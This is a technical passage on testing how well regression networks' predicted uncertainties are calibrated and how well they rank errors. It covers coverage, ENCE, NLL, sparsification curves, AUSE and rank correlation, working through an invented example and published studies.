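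The constant σ is harder to detect. Its 90% intervals cover 93% of the true values overall, which suggests slight caution, but they cover 97% for easy inputs and only 54% for hard ones. Its 95% intervals cover 95.4%, almost exactly the intended share. The problem is easier to see at lower levels, where 77% of the true values fall within one σ, compared with the 68% expected for Gaussian errors. Using a single σ for both kinds of input produces many small z-scores and a few very large ones, and the many small ones raise coverage at the lower levels.

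Testing several levels can therefore show that the z-scores aren't Gaussian, but not why. The same pattern would appear if σ were correct at every input but the noise had heavier tails than a Gaussian, meaning very large errors were more common.

The usual formal definition comes from Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*. Let F_x be the cumulative distribution that the network predicts at x, so that F_x⁻¹(p) is the value below which it places a probability of p. A network has quantile calibration if

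$$P\big(y \le F_x^{-1}(p)\big) = p \quad \text{for all } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

The probability is taken over all inputs together. To test calibration, Kuleshov and colleagues choose levels p₁ to p_m, find the share p̂_j of true values that fall below the predicted quantile at each level, and plot these shares against the levels. A calibrated network gives a diagonal line. Their calibration error is the weighted sum of the squared gaps, Σ w_j(p_j − p̂_j)². Because the quantiles are one-sided, the plot also shows bias. In the example where predictions are 0.5 too low, only 31% of true values fall below the predicted median.

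Kuleshov and colleagues point out that intervals of the same width everywhere can be calibrated and still be of little use for finding uncertain inputs. They therefore also measure sharpness, the average predicted variance, where lower is better. In the invented case, this measure doesn't distinguish the true σ from the constant one, because the average variance is 1.8 for both. For the same predictions, all estimates whose average variance matches the mean squared error have the same average variance. The *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026) describes average interval width as another measure of sharpness, and this does distinguish them. The 90% intervals are on average 3.9 wide for the true σ and 4.4 wide for the constant one.

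Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019) raised a more serious objection in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*. They generated 50,000 points whose true spread ranged from 0.1 to 1, trained a network to predict the mean, and used random numbers between 1 and 10 as σ. They then applied the correction proposed by Kuleshov and colleagues, which relabels the probability levels to match those observed on separate data. Afterwards the quantile plot was almost perfect, although σ was still unrelated to the true spread. They got the same result with an object detector whose variance output had not been trained.

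The shuffled σ in the invented case shows how this can happen even without a correction. It covers 51% and 67% of the true values at the two lower levels, almost exactly the intended shares, because intervals that are too wide for some inputs make up for intervals that are too narrow for others. Coverage over the whole test set describes the inputs only as a group, so a user who needs σ for particular inputs has to divide the test set and measure coverage in each part.

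### Bins of similar σ

Levi and colleagues proposed a stricter definition, which requires σ to match the errors separately at each of its values:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\mu(x))^2 \mid \sigma(x)=\sigma\big] = \sigma^2 \quad \text{for every } \sigma$$

Exact values of σ seldom repeat, so the test sorts the inputs by σ and divides them into N bins of equal size. In each bin j, it compares the root mean variance (RMV) with the root mean squared error (RMSE):

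$$\mathrm{RMV}_j^2 = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i\,\text{in bin}\,j}\sigma_i^2, \qquad \mathrm{RMSE}_j^2 = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i\,\text{in bin}\,j}(y_i-\mu_i)^2$$

Here n_j is the number of inputs in bin j. The expected normalised calibration error (ENCE) is the average relative gap:

$$\mathrm{ENCE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{|\mathrm{RMV}_j-\mathrm{RMSE}_j|}{\mathrm{RMV}_j}$$

For the halved σ, the RMSE is twice the RMV in every bin, so the ENCE is 100%. For the shuffled σ, the RMSE is 1.34 in every bin, while the RMV is 1 in nine of the ten bins and 3 in the last. This gives an ENCE of 36%, so the ENCE detects the error in the shuffled σ, which had passed the coverage test at 68%.

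ENCE uses the absolute gap between RMSE and RMV, so it doesn't show whether σ is too large or too small. It helps to also plot RMSE against RMV, where points above the diagonal mark bins in which σ is too small. When Levi and colleagues tested a detector that draws boxes around objects in road scenes, the ENCE of the four box coordinates ranged from 12.6% to 25.4%. The plotted curves rose, which means that larger σ went with larger errors, but they lay entirely above the diagonal, so σ was too small throughout.

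The constant σ still passes, with an ENCE of 0%. Every input has the same σ, so the division into bins is arbitrary, and each bin has an RMSE of about 1.34. Levi and colleagues foresaw this and suggested reporting the coefficient of variation of σ, its standard deviation divided by its mean, alongside the ENCE. This is 0 for the constant σ and 0.5 for the other three estimates. It measures only how much σ varies, and the shuffled σ varies as much as the true one, so it has to be read together with the ENCE. Ranking measures test whether σ is larger for the inputs with larger errors.

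### Calibration by σ and calibration by input

Bins of similar σ can still mix inputs for which σ is too large with inputs for which it is too small. Pernot (2023), in *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification*, distinguishes two requirements that go beyond the overall average:

$$\text{consistency: } \langle z^2 \mid \sigma\rangle = 1 \text{ for every } \sigma, \qquad \text{adaptivity: } \langle z^2 \mid x\rangle = 1 \text{ for every input } x$$

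The angle brackets denote an average. The ENCE usually tests consistency, but most users want adaptivity because they choose inputs by their properties rather than by σ. The constant σ is consistent but not adaptive, with a mean z² of 0.56 on the easy inputs and 5 on the hard ones.

Pernot shows the difference on a real case, the energies of 13,885 molecules from the QM9 dataset. Other researchers had predicted these energies with a neural network and corrected σ on separate data. The mean z² was 0.96. Pernot divided the molecules into 100 bins and computed a 95% confidence interval for the mean z² in each. With perfect calibration, about 95% of these intervals should contain 1. When he sorted the molecules by σ to form the bins, 86% did, which is a little low but shows no clear pattern. Only 60% did when he sorted them by molecular mass, and 62% when he sorted them by the fraction of heteroatoms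 (atoms other than carbon and hydrogen).

For molecules lighter than about 120 daltons, the mean z² was around 0.5, so σ was about 1.4 times too large. A chemist working only with light molecules would get error bars that are too wide, even though the overall average and the test by σ had both looked acceptable.

Testing adaptivity requires choosing a property by which to sort the samples. For images or graphs, Pernot suggests a simple proxy such as size, a low-dimensional summary of the input, or the predicted value. The predicted value can be closely related to the error, however, which may create misleading patterns. He also considered random groups but decided against them, because a random group seldom isolates a local fault and, when it does, the cause remains unclear. Even with well-chosen properties, the test still averages over each bin. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification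 techniques in deep learning* (2025), which examined models that interpret pulse signals, makes this point about binned measures in general.

### How many points and how many bins

With n test inputs, the observed coverage at level p has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). At the 90% level, this is 3 percentage points for 100 inputs and about 1 point for 1,000. In the invented case, distinguishing the gap between 93% and 90% from chance would take about 400 test inputs, while the gap between 77% and 68% would take about 100. This is another reason to test the lower levels.

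For Gaussian z-scores, the mean of z² has a standard error of √(2/n), which is 0.14 for 100 inputs and 0.045 for 1,000. The standard error is larger when the z-scores have heavier tails. For the constant σ it is about 2.7/√n, nearly double the Gaussian value, because the few hard inputs contribute so much to the mean.

The ENCE has an additional problem, which Pernot (2023) describes in *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics*. It averages absolute gaps, and chance produces a gap in every bin even when σ is perfect. More bins mean fewer inputs in each and larger chance gaps. For perfectly calibrated Gaussian errors, M test inputs and N bins, the expected value is approximately

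$$\mathrm{ENCE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{N}{\pi M}}$$

With 5,000 inputs, a perfect estimate has an expected ENCE of about 2.5% for 10 bins, 5% for 36 bins and 8% for 100 bins. An ENCE of 5% can therefore come from a perfect estimate or a faulty one, depending on the number of inputs N and bins M. When σ is badly wrong, the gaps between predicted and actual error all have the same sign, and the ENCE hardly depends on the number of bins. The ENCE therefore measures large faults well but is ambiguous when an estimate is nearly right. Comparisons between methods need the same test data and the same bins.

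Pernot proposes correcting the ENCE by computing it for several numbers of bins N, plotting it against √N, fitting a straight line, and taking the intercept at N = 0. For a perfect estimate, this intercept should be 0 within its confidence interval. On the QM9 energies, the published ENCE was about 5% with 15 bins, but the intercept was 1.9 ± 0.3%, so a small but real miscalibration remained. Several very large errors at large σ had raised the score by inflating a single bin.

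Each bin also needs enough inputs to give a reliable average. Pernot recommends at least 100, which gives nominal 95% confidence intervals for the mean z² a true coverage of at least 90%. If the z-scores are heavy-tailed, reaching 95% coverage can take 1,000 inputs per bin. He suggests setting the number of bins to the square root of the number of test inputs, and using the share of passing bins only when there are more than 10,000 test inputs. With 500 labelled examples, one can check the overall averages and perhaps five bins, which will reveal a coarse trend but miss a problem confined to a small group of inputs.

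Ties in σ are another difficulty. The 13,885 energies had only 138 distinct values of σ because of the earlier correction, so the order of the data determined which tied molecules went into which bin. Pernot repeated the binning 1,000 times with the data in random order and found that the effect was small in this case.

### When a few extreme cases decide the result

Squared quantities are sensitive to extreme values, and errors in real datasets often have heavy tails. In *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions*, Pernot (2024) compared the two average tests on nine sets of predictions from chemistry and materials science. One test checks whether the mean z² is 1, and the other checks whether the overall RMV equals the RMSE. Both used a 95% confidence interval from bootstrapping, which resamples the test data many times to see how much a statistic varies. Although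 the tests make the same assumption about errors and σ, they gave different results on five of the nine sets. They agreed on only 14 of a further 33 sets.

The two tests disagree partly because of the σ values. A few very large ones can dominate the RMV, but they have little influence on the z-score test because a large σ makes z small. When Pernot removed the 5% of inputs with the largest σ, the tests agreed notably better on three of the five sets where they had disagreed. On the other two, the errors caused the disagreement.

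He also ran both tests on simulated datasets that were calibrated by construction. A sound 95% test should accept about 95% of them. When only the σ values had heavy tails, the z² test did so, but the RMV test's acceptance rate fell below 80% in the worst case. When the z-scores themselves had very heavy tails, acceptance fell to 65%. A test can also accept a dataset it should reject. One of the 33 real sets, on the elastic properties of materials, had a mean z² of about 820 and still passed. Five extreme errors among its 5,905 materials caused the huge mean and also widened the confidence interval so much that it included 1.

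Pernot concludes that the z² test is the better of the two but not fully reliable. He sees three options. The first is to add the worst cases to the training data and retrain until the tails shrink. The second is to give up formal validation for such data and judge calibration from plots. The third, which he considers the most promising, is to replace standard deviations with prediction intervals or whole distributions.

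Later that year, Pernot (2024) tried a simple version of the third option in *On the good reliability of an interval-based metric to validate prediction uncertainty*, testing only whether 95% of the true values lie within 1.96σ of the prediction. An extreme error counts as one miss in this test, however large it is. He justified the test by noting that the z-scores in nearly all of the 33 datasets closely followed a Student's t distribution, a bell curve with adjustable tails. If such a distribution has a variance of 1 and more than three degrees of freedom (fewer degrees mean heavier tails), the share within ±1.96 stays within half a percentage point of 95%.

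Of the 33 datasets, 18 passed this test and five failed, all with coverage slightly too high but never above 97%. Pernot considered the other ten untestable because their tails were so extreme, compared with 16 for the z² test. He identifies these cases by measuring how far the mean of z² lies from its median, on a scale from −1 to 1 where Gaussian z-scores give about 0.64. He treats a dataset as untestable if this value exceeds 0.85 for the coverage test or 0.8 for the z² test.

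The test is robust at 95% because coverage there barely depends on the shape of the distribution, but for the same reason it misses most of what the shape could reveal. The constant σ in the invented case passes it. At one σ, coverage does depend on the tails. All 33 real datasets had more than the expected share of true values within one σ of the prediction, which an observer could mistake for a sign of cautious σ values. Pernot therefore followed the overall test by dividing each of the 18 datasets that had passed into 20 bins by σ. Few bins failed, with at most four failures in any dataset. He did not bin by input properties in this study, so it establishes consistency but does not test adaptivity.

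The *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* recommends a scatter plot of predicted variance against error to spot outliers. The plot is quick to make and worth checking before running any of these tests. If five points out of thousands determine the mean of z², the plot will show them.

### What the NLL rewards

The NLL, which doubles as a score on new data, can be written in terms of the z-scores:

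$$\mathrm{NLL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\langle z^2\rangle + \langle \ln\sigma^2\rangle + \ln 2\pi\big)$$

For fixed predictions, the true σ gives the best NLL on average, but the NLL also depends on the predictions. In the invented case, a second network could have errors half as large as the first network's, 0.5 on easy inputs and 1.5 on hard ones, but still predict a σ of 1 and 3. Its σ would be twice as large as it should be everywhere, with a mean z² of 0.25. Its NLL without the constant would still be 0.23, much better than the 0.61 of the perfectly calibrated first network.

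*How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?* discusses a prominent example, the paper that introduced dropout as an uncertainty estimate. That paper reported likelihoods better than or comparable to those of two rival methods on all ten datasets. Dropout's predictions were also more accurate on nine of the ten, so it isn't clear whether its estimates of σ were any better.

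A single NLL value is also hard to judge, since nobody knows the best achievable value in advance. However, the part caused by an overall scale error can be calculated as ½(m − 1 − ln m), where m is the mean of z². For the halved σ, this part is 0.81, which is the whole difference between its NLL of 1.42 and the true σ's 0.61. For the constant σ, this part is zero, but the NLL is still 0.18 worse than it could be because the constant σ assigns the same uncertainty to every input.

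The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), an alternative to the NLL, compares the whole predicted distribution with the observed value. Like the NLL, it is a proper score, meaning that the true distribution has the best expected score. It is in the units of the target. For very large errors it grows in proportion to the error, whereas the Gaussian NLL grows with its square, so a few extreme cases distort the CRPS less. It still depends on both the accuracy of the predictions and the quality of σ.

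The choice of score can change the conclusion. In *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*, Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025) applied 13 calibration measures to 26 datasets and found that the measures often ranked the same results differently. They warn that a researcher could pick whichever measure makes a method look successful. Some disagreement is expected because they count accuracy as part of calibration, and several of the measures reward accuracy to different degrees.

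They judged the ENCE and the coverage width-based criterion (CWC) the most dependable measures. This doesn't conflict with Pernot's criticism of the ENCE, because they used it to compare results and he objects to using it as a pass/fail test. The CWC is the average interval width divided by the range of the target, multiplied by a penalty if coverage is below the nominal level. With the penalty setting its inventors proposed, a shortfall of 10 percentage points multiplies the score by about 150, and even the smallest shortfall doubles it. A perfectly calibrated σ has slightly low coverage on about half of all test sets by chance, so on small test sets an estimate whose intervals are a little too wide can get a better CWC.

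## Checking that the ranking finds the large errors

The constant σ of 1.34 has a mean z² of 1 and a binned error of 0%, but it doesn't help someone choose which predictions to withhold. That person needs a test that compares the ranking of inputs by σ with their ranking by actual error.

### Dropping the most uncertain inputs

The most direct test copies what the user will do with σ. Its usual name is sparsification, and chemists call the resulting plot a confidence curve. It has four steps:

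1. Sort the test inputs by σ.
2. Remove the inputs with the largest σ, a few percent at a time.
3. After each removal, compute the average error of the inputs that remain.
4. Plot this error against the share removed.

If σ ranks the inputs well, the curve falls steadily. A flat curve means removing inputs by σ works no better than removing them at random, and a rising curve means the errors are largest where σ is small. The usual reference is an oracle curve, made by removing the inputs with the largest true errors first, which is the best any method can do on the same predictions.

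In the invented case, the 10% of inputs with the largest true σ are exactly the hard ones. Dropping them lowers the RMSE from 1.34 to 1.00, and the curve is flat after that because all the remaining inputs have σ = 1. The oracle reaches 0.88 after dropping 10%, but about half of the inputs it drops are easy ones whose errors happened to be large, which nobody could have identified in advance.

Ilg, Çiçek and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Estimates and Multi-Hypotheses Networks for Optical Flow*, applied the test to networks that estimate how each pixel moves between two video frames. For their best method, removing the 20% of pixels with the highest predicted uncertainty halved the average error. Each method makes different errors and so has a different oracle curve, so they compared methods by subtracting each method's oracle curve from its own curve. The area under the resulting curve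 is called the area under the sparsification error, or AUSE. *Probabilistic Pyramidal Optical Flow via Iterated Extended Kalman Filtering over Image Resolutions* (2026) calls AUSE the canonical quality measure for uncertainty estimates.

Ilg and colleagues described the AUSE in words, and Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep regression*, supplied a formula:

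$$\mathrm{AUSE} = \int_0^1 \frac{M_\sigma(f) - M_{\text{oracle}}(f)}{M(0)}\, df$$

Here M_σ(f) is the average absolute error after removing the fraction f of inputs with the largest σ, M_oracle(f) is the same average for the oracle, and M(0) is the average error on the whole test set. A lower AUSE is better. *ImmuVis* (2026) notes that the AUSE is 0 only if σ puts the inputs in the same order as their true errors.

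By this formula, the true σ in the invented case has an AUSE of about 0.45. The constant σ and the shuffled σ, which contain no information about which inputs are hard, both have an AUSE of about 0.61. The oracle's AUSE is 0 because it ranks inputs by their actual errors. Without using those errors, no σ can do better than about 0.45 on these data.

The AUSE also depends on how it treats the size of the errors. *ImmuVis*, a model for images of tissue, reports one AUSE based on the RMSE and another based on the mean absolute error, which is less sensitive to outliers. Some papers do not divide by M(0). *Measuring and Modeling Uncertainty Degree for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2023) objects that a more accurate model can then get a lower AUSE even though its σ is no better related to its errors. *Image Fidelity is Not Field Fidelity* (2026) therefore uses a normalised AUSE to compare ranking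 across conditions and gives the raw values only for reference.

Normalising removes the scale of the errors, but accuracy still has to be checked separately. In Ilg and colleagues' comparison, a single network with a variance output had an AUSE of 0.133. Its average error was 3.62, compared with 3.40 for the same network without a variance output. The AUSE doesn't measure this loss of accuracy because it compares each method only with an oracle built from that method's own errors.

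### Catching the large errors

Sparsification summarises all the errors, but many users care only about errors above some threshold. *Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials* (2023) sets such a threshold and labels every test point above it as high-error. If inputs with a large σ are flagged, precision is the share of flagged inputs that are high-error, and recall is the share of high-error inputs that are flagged.

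In the invented case, suppose a user flags the hard 10% of inputs using the true σ and counts any error above 3 as large. Such an error is more than three standard deviations for an easy input, which happens 0.27% of the time, but more than one standard deviation for a hard input, which happens 32% of the time. Out of 10,000 inputs, about 317 hard ones and 24 easy ones have an error above 3. The flags catch 93% of the large errors, although only 32% of the flagged inputs have one.

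The precision of 32% is close to the highest possible value. Only 3.4% of all inputs have an error above 3, so flagging 10% of the inputs cannot give a precision above 34%. The other 68% of the flagged inputs do not count against σ, because they are hard inputs whose errors happened to be small.

Precision and recall both depend on the limit above which an error counts as large. With a limit of 2, the same flags have a precision of 50% and a recall of only 55%, because the errors on many easy inputs also exceed it. The user should base the limit on the application, for example on the largest error an engineer can tolerate, and set it before seeing the results.

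### Rank correlation

Spearman's rank correlation measures in one number how closely the ordering of samples by σ matches their ordering by absolute error. It replaces each σ by its position in the sorted list of σ values, does the same for the absolute errors, and computes the ordinary correlation between the two sets of positions. A negative value means larger σ tends to go with smaller errors.

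The table gives the ranking measures for the invented case. The constant σ does not rank the inputs, so its row assumes that the user flags 10% of them at random.

| Estimate | Precision for errors above 3 | Recall for errors above 3 | RMSE after dropping 10% | AUSE | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True σ | 32% | 93% | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| True σ halved | 32% | 93% | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
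| Constant σ of 1.34 | 3% | 10% | 1.34 | 0.61 | Undefined |
| True σ shuffled | 3% | 10% | 1.34 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Oracle | 34% | 100% | 0.88 | 0 | 1 |

The halved σ gets exactly the same results as the true σ, even though it is poorly calibrated. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) notes that the rank correlation stays the same under any transformation that preserves the order of the σ values, including a typical recalibration.

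*Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists* (Pernot, 2022) re-examines two published models that estimate the uncertainty of predicted reaction rates. Both models ranked the inputs by uncertainty in the same order, so their confidence curves were identical, but the first model's intervals were up to eight times too wide and the second's were at most about twice too wide. Either model could be used to choose which reactions to measure next, but the first would give poor error bars.

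The rank correlation between a correct σ and the size of the error also depends on the mix of test inputs. It is 0.31 in the invented case, where 10% of the inputs are hard, and would be 0.51 if half of them were. Rasmussen and colleagues simulated Gaussian errors from known σ values and found a rank correlation of 0.55 when σ covered a wide range. It fell to 0.31 when σ ran only from 0.5 to 1.5, a range they consider more realistic for chemical data. The correlation is lower over a narrow range because, when two inputs have almost the same σ, either one is about equally likely to have the larger error.

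Without a benchmark, people interpret similar correlations very differently. Rasmussen and colleagues describe one group that took correlations between 0.2 and 0.65 as evidence that its σ was a useful guide to error. Another group obtained 0.52 and warned readers not to expect the order of the σ values to closely match the order of the errors.

### Why a perfect σ scores well below 1

The best possible Pearson correlation between σ² and the squared error has a simple formula. Suppose σ is exactly right, so that each error is e = σz, where z is a standard Gaussian variable independent of σ. Let m be the mean of σ² over the test inputs, and let c be the standard deviation of σ² divided by m.

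Since z² averages 1, the covariance between σ² and e² is the variance of σ², which is c²m². The variance of e² is larger, because it includes the randomness of z. Using E[z⁴] = 3,

$$\mathrm{Var}(e^2) = 3\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma^4] - m^2 = 3m^2(1+c^2) - m^2 = m^2(3c^2+2)$$

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

$$\mathrm{corr}(\sigma^2, e^2) = \frac{c^2m^2}{cm \cdot m\sqrt{3c^2+2}} = \frac{c}{\sqrt{3c^2+2}}$$

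The correlation rises with c but never exceeds 1/√3, or about 0.577. In the invented case, σ² is 1 for 90% of the inputs and 9 for the rest, so its mean is 1.8, its standard deviation is 2.4 and c = 2.4/1.8 = 1.33. The correlation is then 0.49, even though the predicted σ is exactly right for every input.

Heavier tails in z lower the maximum correlation. If E[z⁴] is κ instead of 3, the correlation becomes c/√(κc² + κ − 1), which cannot exceed 1/√κ. A Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom has κ = 9, so the maximum is 0.33, and the perfect σ in the invented case reaches only 0.27.

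Economists met the same problem when forecasting volatility, the standard deviation of a financial return. Andersen and Bollerslev (1998), in *Answering the Skeptics*, showed that even a correct volatility model should be expected to explain only a small share of the variation in squared returns. Many earlier studies had found that standard models explained only a few percent, and some people had concluded that the models were of little use. Andersen and Bollerslev studied GARCH(1,1), which computes each day's variance from the previous day's variance and squared return. The share of variation it explains, R², is the square of the correlation above and cannot exceed 1/κ, or one third for Gaussian errors.

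Using parameters estimated from five years of daily exchange rates, they also calculated that a perfectly correct model would have an R² of 0.064 for the German mark against the dollar and 0.096 for the yen. On the following year's returns, the observed values were 0.047 and 0.026. By the formula above, an R² of 0.064 corresponds to c ≈ 0.40, so the variance did not change enough from day to day to explain much of the variation in squared returns.

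Andersen and Bollerslev then replaced the squared daily return, which is a noisy measure of that day's volatility. They used the sum of squared returns over short intervals within the day, which is much more accurate. In simulations based on the fitted models, the R² of the same forecasts rose for both currencies, to about 0.4 with hourly returns and 0.48 with five-minute returns.

Repeated measurements would have the same effect in regression. If each input has k independent errors and one averages their squares, the correlation for a perfect σ becomes

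$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{c^2 + 2(1+c^2)/k}}$$

In the invented example, the correlation is 0.49 with one measurement per input and 0.87 with ten. With one measurement per input, a low correlation can result from a poor σ, a σ that varies little, or the randomness of single errors.

The limit of 0.577 applies only to the correlation between σ² and the squared error. The correlation between σ and the absolute error is at most 0.80 for Gaussian errors, and their rank correlation can come close to 1 if σ varies enough. In *On Uncertainty Prediction for Deep-Learning-based Particle Image Velocimetry*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the Gaussian NLL and obtained rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.77 on three test images of fluid flow.

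The measures can move in opposite directions. If half the inputs in the invented case were hard, the correlation between the squares would fall from 0.49 to 0.40, while the rank correlation would rise from 0.31 to 0.51. A published correlation is therefore hard to interpret unless its authors say which quantities they correlated.

### References that allow for chance

The oracle has the same weakness as a target correlation of 1, because it would require every error to equal exactly +σ or −σ. *Confidence curves for UQ validation* (Pernot, 2022) calls this very implausible for a quantity that describes a spread, and recommends against using the oracle to judge a standard deviation. *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics* (Pernot, 2023) repeats this advice.

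His alternative is a probabilistic reference, built from the network's own σ values:

1. For each test input, draw an artificial error from a distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
2. Compute the confidence curve for these artificial errors.
3. Repeat many times, for example 500, and record the average curve and the band that contains 95% of the curves.
4. Compare the curve for the real errors with this band.

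Pernot recommends using the RMSE without normalising it. The average reference curve then doesn't depend on the shape chosen for the artificial errors, although heavier tails widen the band.

Because the reference is in the units of the target, it detects errors of scale that the oracle misses. In the invented case, halving σ makes the real curve twice as high as the reference throughout. Dropping 10% of the inputs lowers the real curve from 1.34 to 1.00 and the reference from 0.67 to 0.50. The shuffled σ also fails, since its real curve stays at 1.34 while its reference falls to 1.00. The constant σ passes because both curves are flat at 1.34, so the real curve needs to fall as well as match the reference.

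Pernot examined a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on 2,040 examples from a real materials dataset on diffusion. The forest's σ was too large by a factor of about √2, and the real curve lay below the reference. After other researchers had recalibrated σ, the reference moved much closer to the real curve. The real curve hardly changed and came no closer to the oracle.

The same method exposed a fault in σ values for perovskites, a class of crystal. The curve dropped suddenly to zero near its end because a group of inputs with σ around 0.01 had errors of less than 0.00000001. The original check, which sorted inputs with similar σ into 15 bins, had not shown this group. The confidence curve has the advantage of needing no bins, but its last few percent are averages over very few inputs, with only ten errors at the final point for a test set of 1,000.

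Rasmussen and colleagues apply the same idea to the rank correlation. They draw artificial errors from the predicted σ values about 1,000 times and use the average rank correlation as the expected value. For nine random forests that predicted a property of molecules, the expected value was only 0.18 to 0.21, so a correlation far below 1 would not by itself have shown a poor ranking. The observed value was lower still, between 0.10 and 0.14. The expected values varied by only about 0.01 between simulations, so the forests ranked the errors worse than their σ values implied.

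A network can still meet a simulated benchmark when its σ doesn't reflect large differences in difficulty between inputs. The benchmark is based on that σ, so a σ that barely varies gets a low benchmark that is easy to meet. Comparing several methods on the same predictions can reveal this, because a more informative σ will lower the remaining error faster.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) bounds the gap between the oracle and a real classifier that may decline to answer. The bound is the sum of five terms: label noise, limits of the model, ranking error, the finite size of the test set, and remaining problems such as distribution shift. Recalibration that preserves the order of the scores does little to reduce the ranking term. Because the other terms also contribute, a method can be far from the oracle without ranking badly.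 In regression too, noise accounts for part of the gap.

### How well mean-variance networks rank real errors

Hirschfeld, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification using Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction*, tested many uncertainty methods on five sets of molecules, with eight random splits of each. No method ranked errors reliably on all five.

Their mean-variance network that reads molecules as graphs did well on one dataset and badly on another. For lipophilicity (how readily a molecule dissolves in fat rather than water) computed with a simple formula, its rank correlation was about 0.65, and the 25% of predictions with the smallest σ had an RMSE 75% below that of the whole test set. For lipophilicity measured in the laboratory, the correlation was about 0.1, and the 25% with the smallest σ had a higher RMSE than the whole test set.

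The formula has no noise, so the errors on the first dataset come from the network and can differ greatly between molecules. The laboratory measurements can be off by about 0.5 on a logarithmic scale, and they cover a narrow range. If the noise is similar for every molecule, even a correct σ would hardly vary and could not rank the errors well. That would explain a correlation near zero, but not why the predictions with the smallest σ were worse than average. Keeping only those predictions would have raised the average error on the laboratory data.

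Hirschfeld and colleagues found no property of a dataset that predicted which case would occur, and concluded that the only way to find out was to try. A good ranking on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that the ranking will be good on another, even with the same type of network. Wang and colleagues found that the ranking got worse on a single task when they added heavy noise or blur to the images.

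### Should one avoid rank correlation?

Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues advise against rank correlation and recommend the AUSE instead, mainly because they found rank correlation unstable on small test sets and closer to zero on larger ones. They compared several measures on four artificial datasets, using 1,000 test points each. They computed each measure for two trained models and for the distribution that generated the data.

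The numbers behind this complaint appear to be wrong. In one dataset, the target is cos(1.5πx) plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.4·|cos(1.5πx)|, for x between −1 and 1. Since σ ranges from 0 to 0.4, the true σ should rank the errors fairly well, but the published rank correlation between the two is only 0.028.

One can check this without running any model. If x is spread evenly, σ in units of 0.4 has a mean of 2/π ≈ 0.637, a mean square of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.308. With Gaussian errors, the Pearson correlation between σ and the absolute error is

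$$\frac{\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\mathrm{sd}(\sigma)}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2] - \tfrac{2}{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma]^2}} = \frac{0.798 \times 0.308}{0.492} \approx 0.50$$

The rank correlation, computed numerically, is about 0.54. With 1,000 test points, chance would change it by only about 0.03, so chance is not a plausible explanation for a correlation this large.

The published AUSE values are also inconsistent with the rank correlations. For the same dataset, the AUSE of the true σ is 0.23, compared with 0.59 on data with constant noise, where σ cannot rank anything. A σ unrelated to the errors could not have lowered the AUSE this way. In another dataset, the targets lie on two separate curves, and an ensemble predicts the midpoint between them with a σ close to the distance to either curve. Its AUSE is 0.0071, almost the same as the oracle's, so its rank correlation should be close to 1, but the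 published value is −0.042.

Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues say the correlations are low because inputs with similar σ can have very different errors. Such differences do explain why the correlation is 0.54 rather than 1, but their effect does not grow with the size of the test set. One possible cause is a programming error. A program that sorts both lists and then correlates the original positions of the sorted items, instead of their ranks, gives values near zero on large test sets unless the two orders are practically identical. The published figures are consistent with this error but don't prove it.

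The claim that rank correlation is unstable therefore has little support, and these experiments do not justify the advice to drop it. A better argument for the AUSE is that it gives more weight to large errors, which matter more to someone withholding predictions. Rank correlation counts a swap between two tiny errors as much as a swap between two large errors the same number of ranks apart.

*Measuring and Modeling Uncertainty Degree for Monocular Depth Estimation* recommends rank correlation instead, because the AUSE depends on the model's accuracy. This objection is strongest for the unnormalised AUSE. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues acknowledge that the AUSE also has no upper bound, so it can show which of two models has the better ranking but not how good either ranking is. They also report that two models whose predicted distributions looked similar scored 0.60 and 1.39 on a dataset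 with a gap in the training inputs.

Some papers report both measures, including *U²Flow* (2026) for optical flow. For a decision about one network, the confidence curve is more useful than either number, because it shows how much error remains after the user withholds the planned share of predictions. If one number is needed, the rank correlation is easy to interpret when reported beside its simulated value, and the AUSE is better for comparing methods on the same predictions.

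## Checking groups of inputs with a second error predictor

Binned tests find a fault only if someone sorts the inputs by the right property. Pernot found the fault in the σ values for molecular energies only by sorting the molecules by mass or by their share of heteroatoms. A chemist might think of mass, but for images, or for a table with a hundred columns, there may be no obvious property to try. Some groups can be found only by combining several properties.

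Overall tests miss these groups because errors in one can cancel errors in another. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) added such offsetting errors to a model's predictions (in μ, not σ). A comparison over the whole dataset flagged at most 0.7% of the runs. An audit that learned its groups from the data located the affected inputs with F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.45 to 0.62.

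A second model can do this searching. The audit has four steps:

1. Compute the first model's loss, such as its squared error, on each input of a held-out dataset.
2. Train a second model on one part of these data to predict the loss from the input.
3. On the other part, measure how far the second model's predictions are from the actual losses.
4. Compare this with how far the first model's own estimate of its loss is from them.

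If the second model predicts the losses better than the first model's own uncertainty estimate does, that estimate is wrong for some recognisable inputs, and the differences between the two estimates show which ones. The losses have to come from held-out data. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021) warn in *DEUP* that a second model trained on the first model's training errors would generally underestimate the uncertainty on new inputs.

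### A classifier's own estimate of its loss

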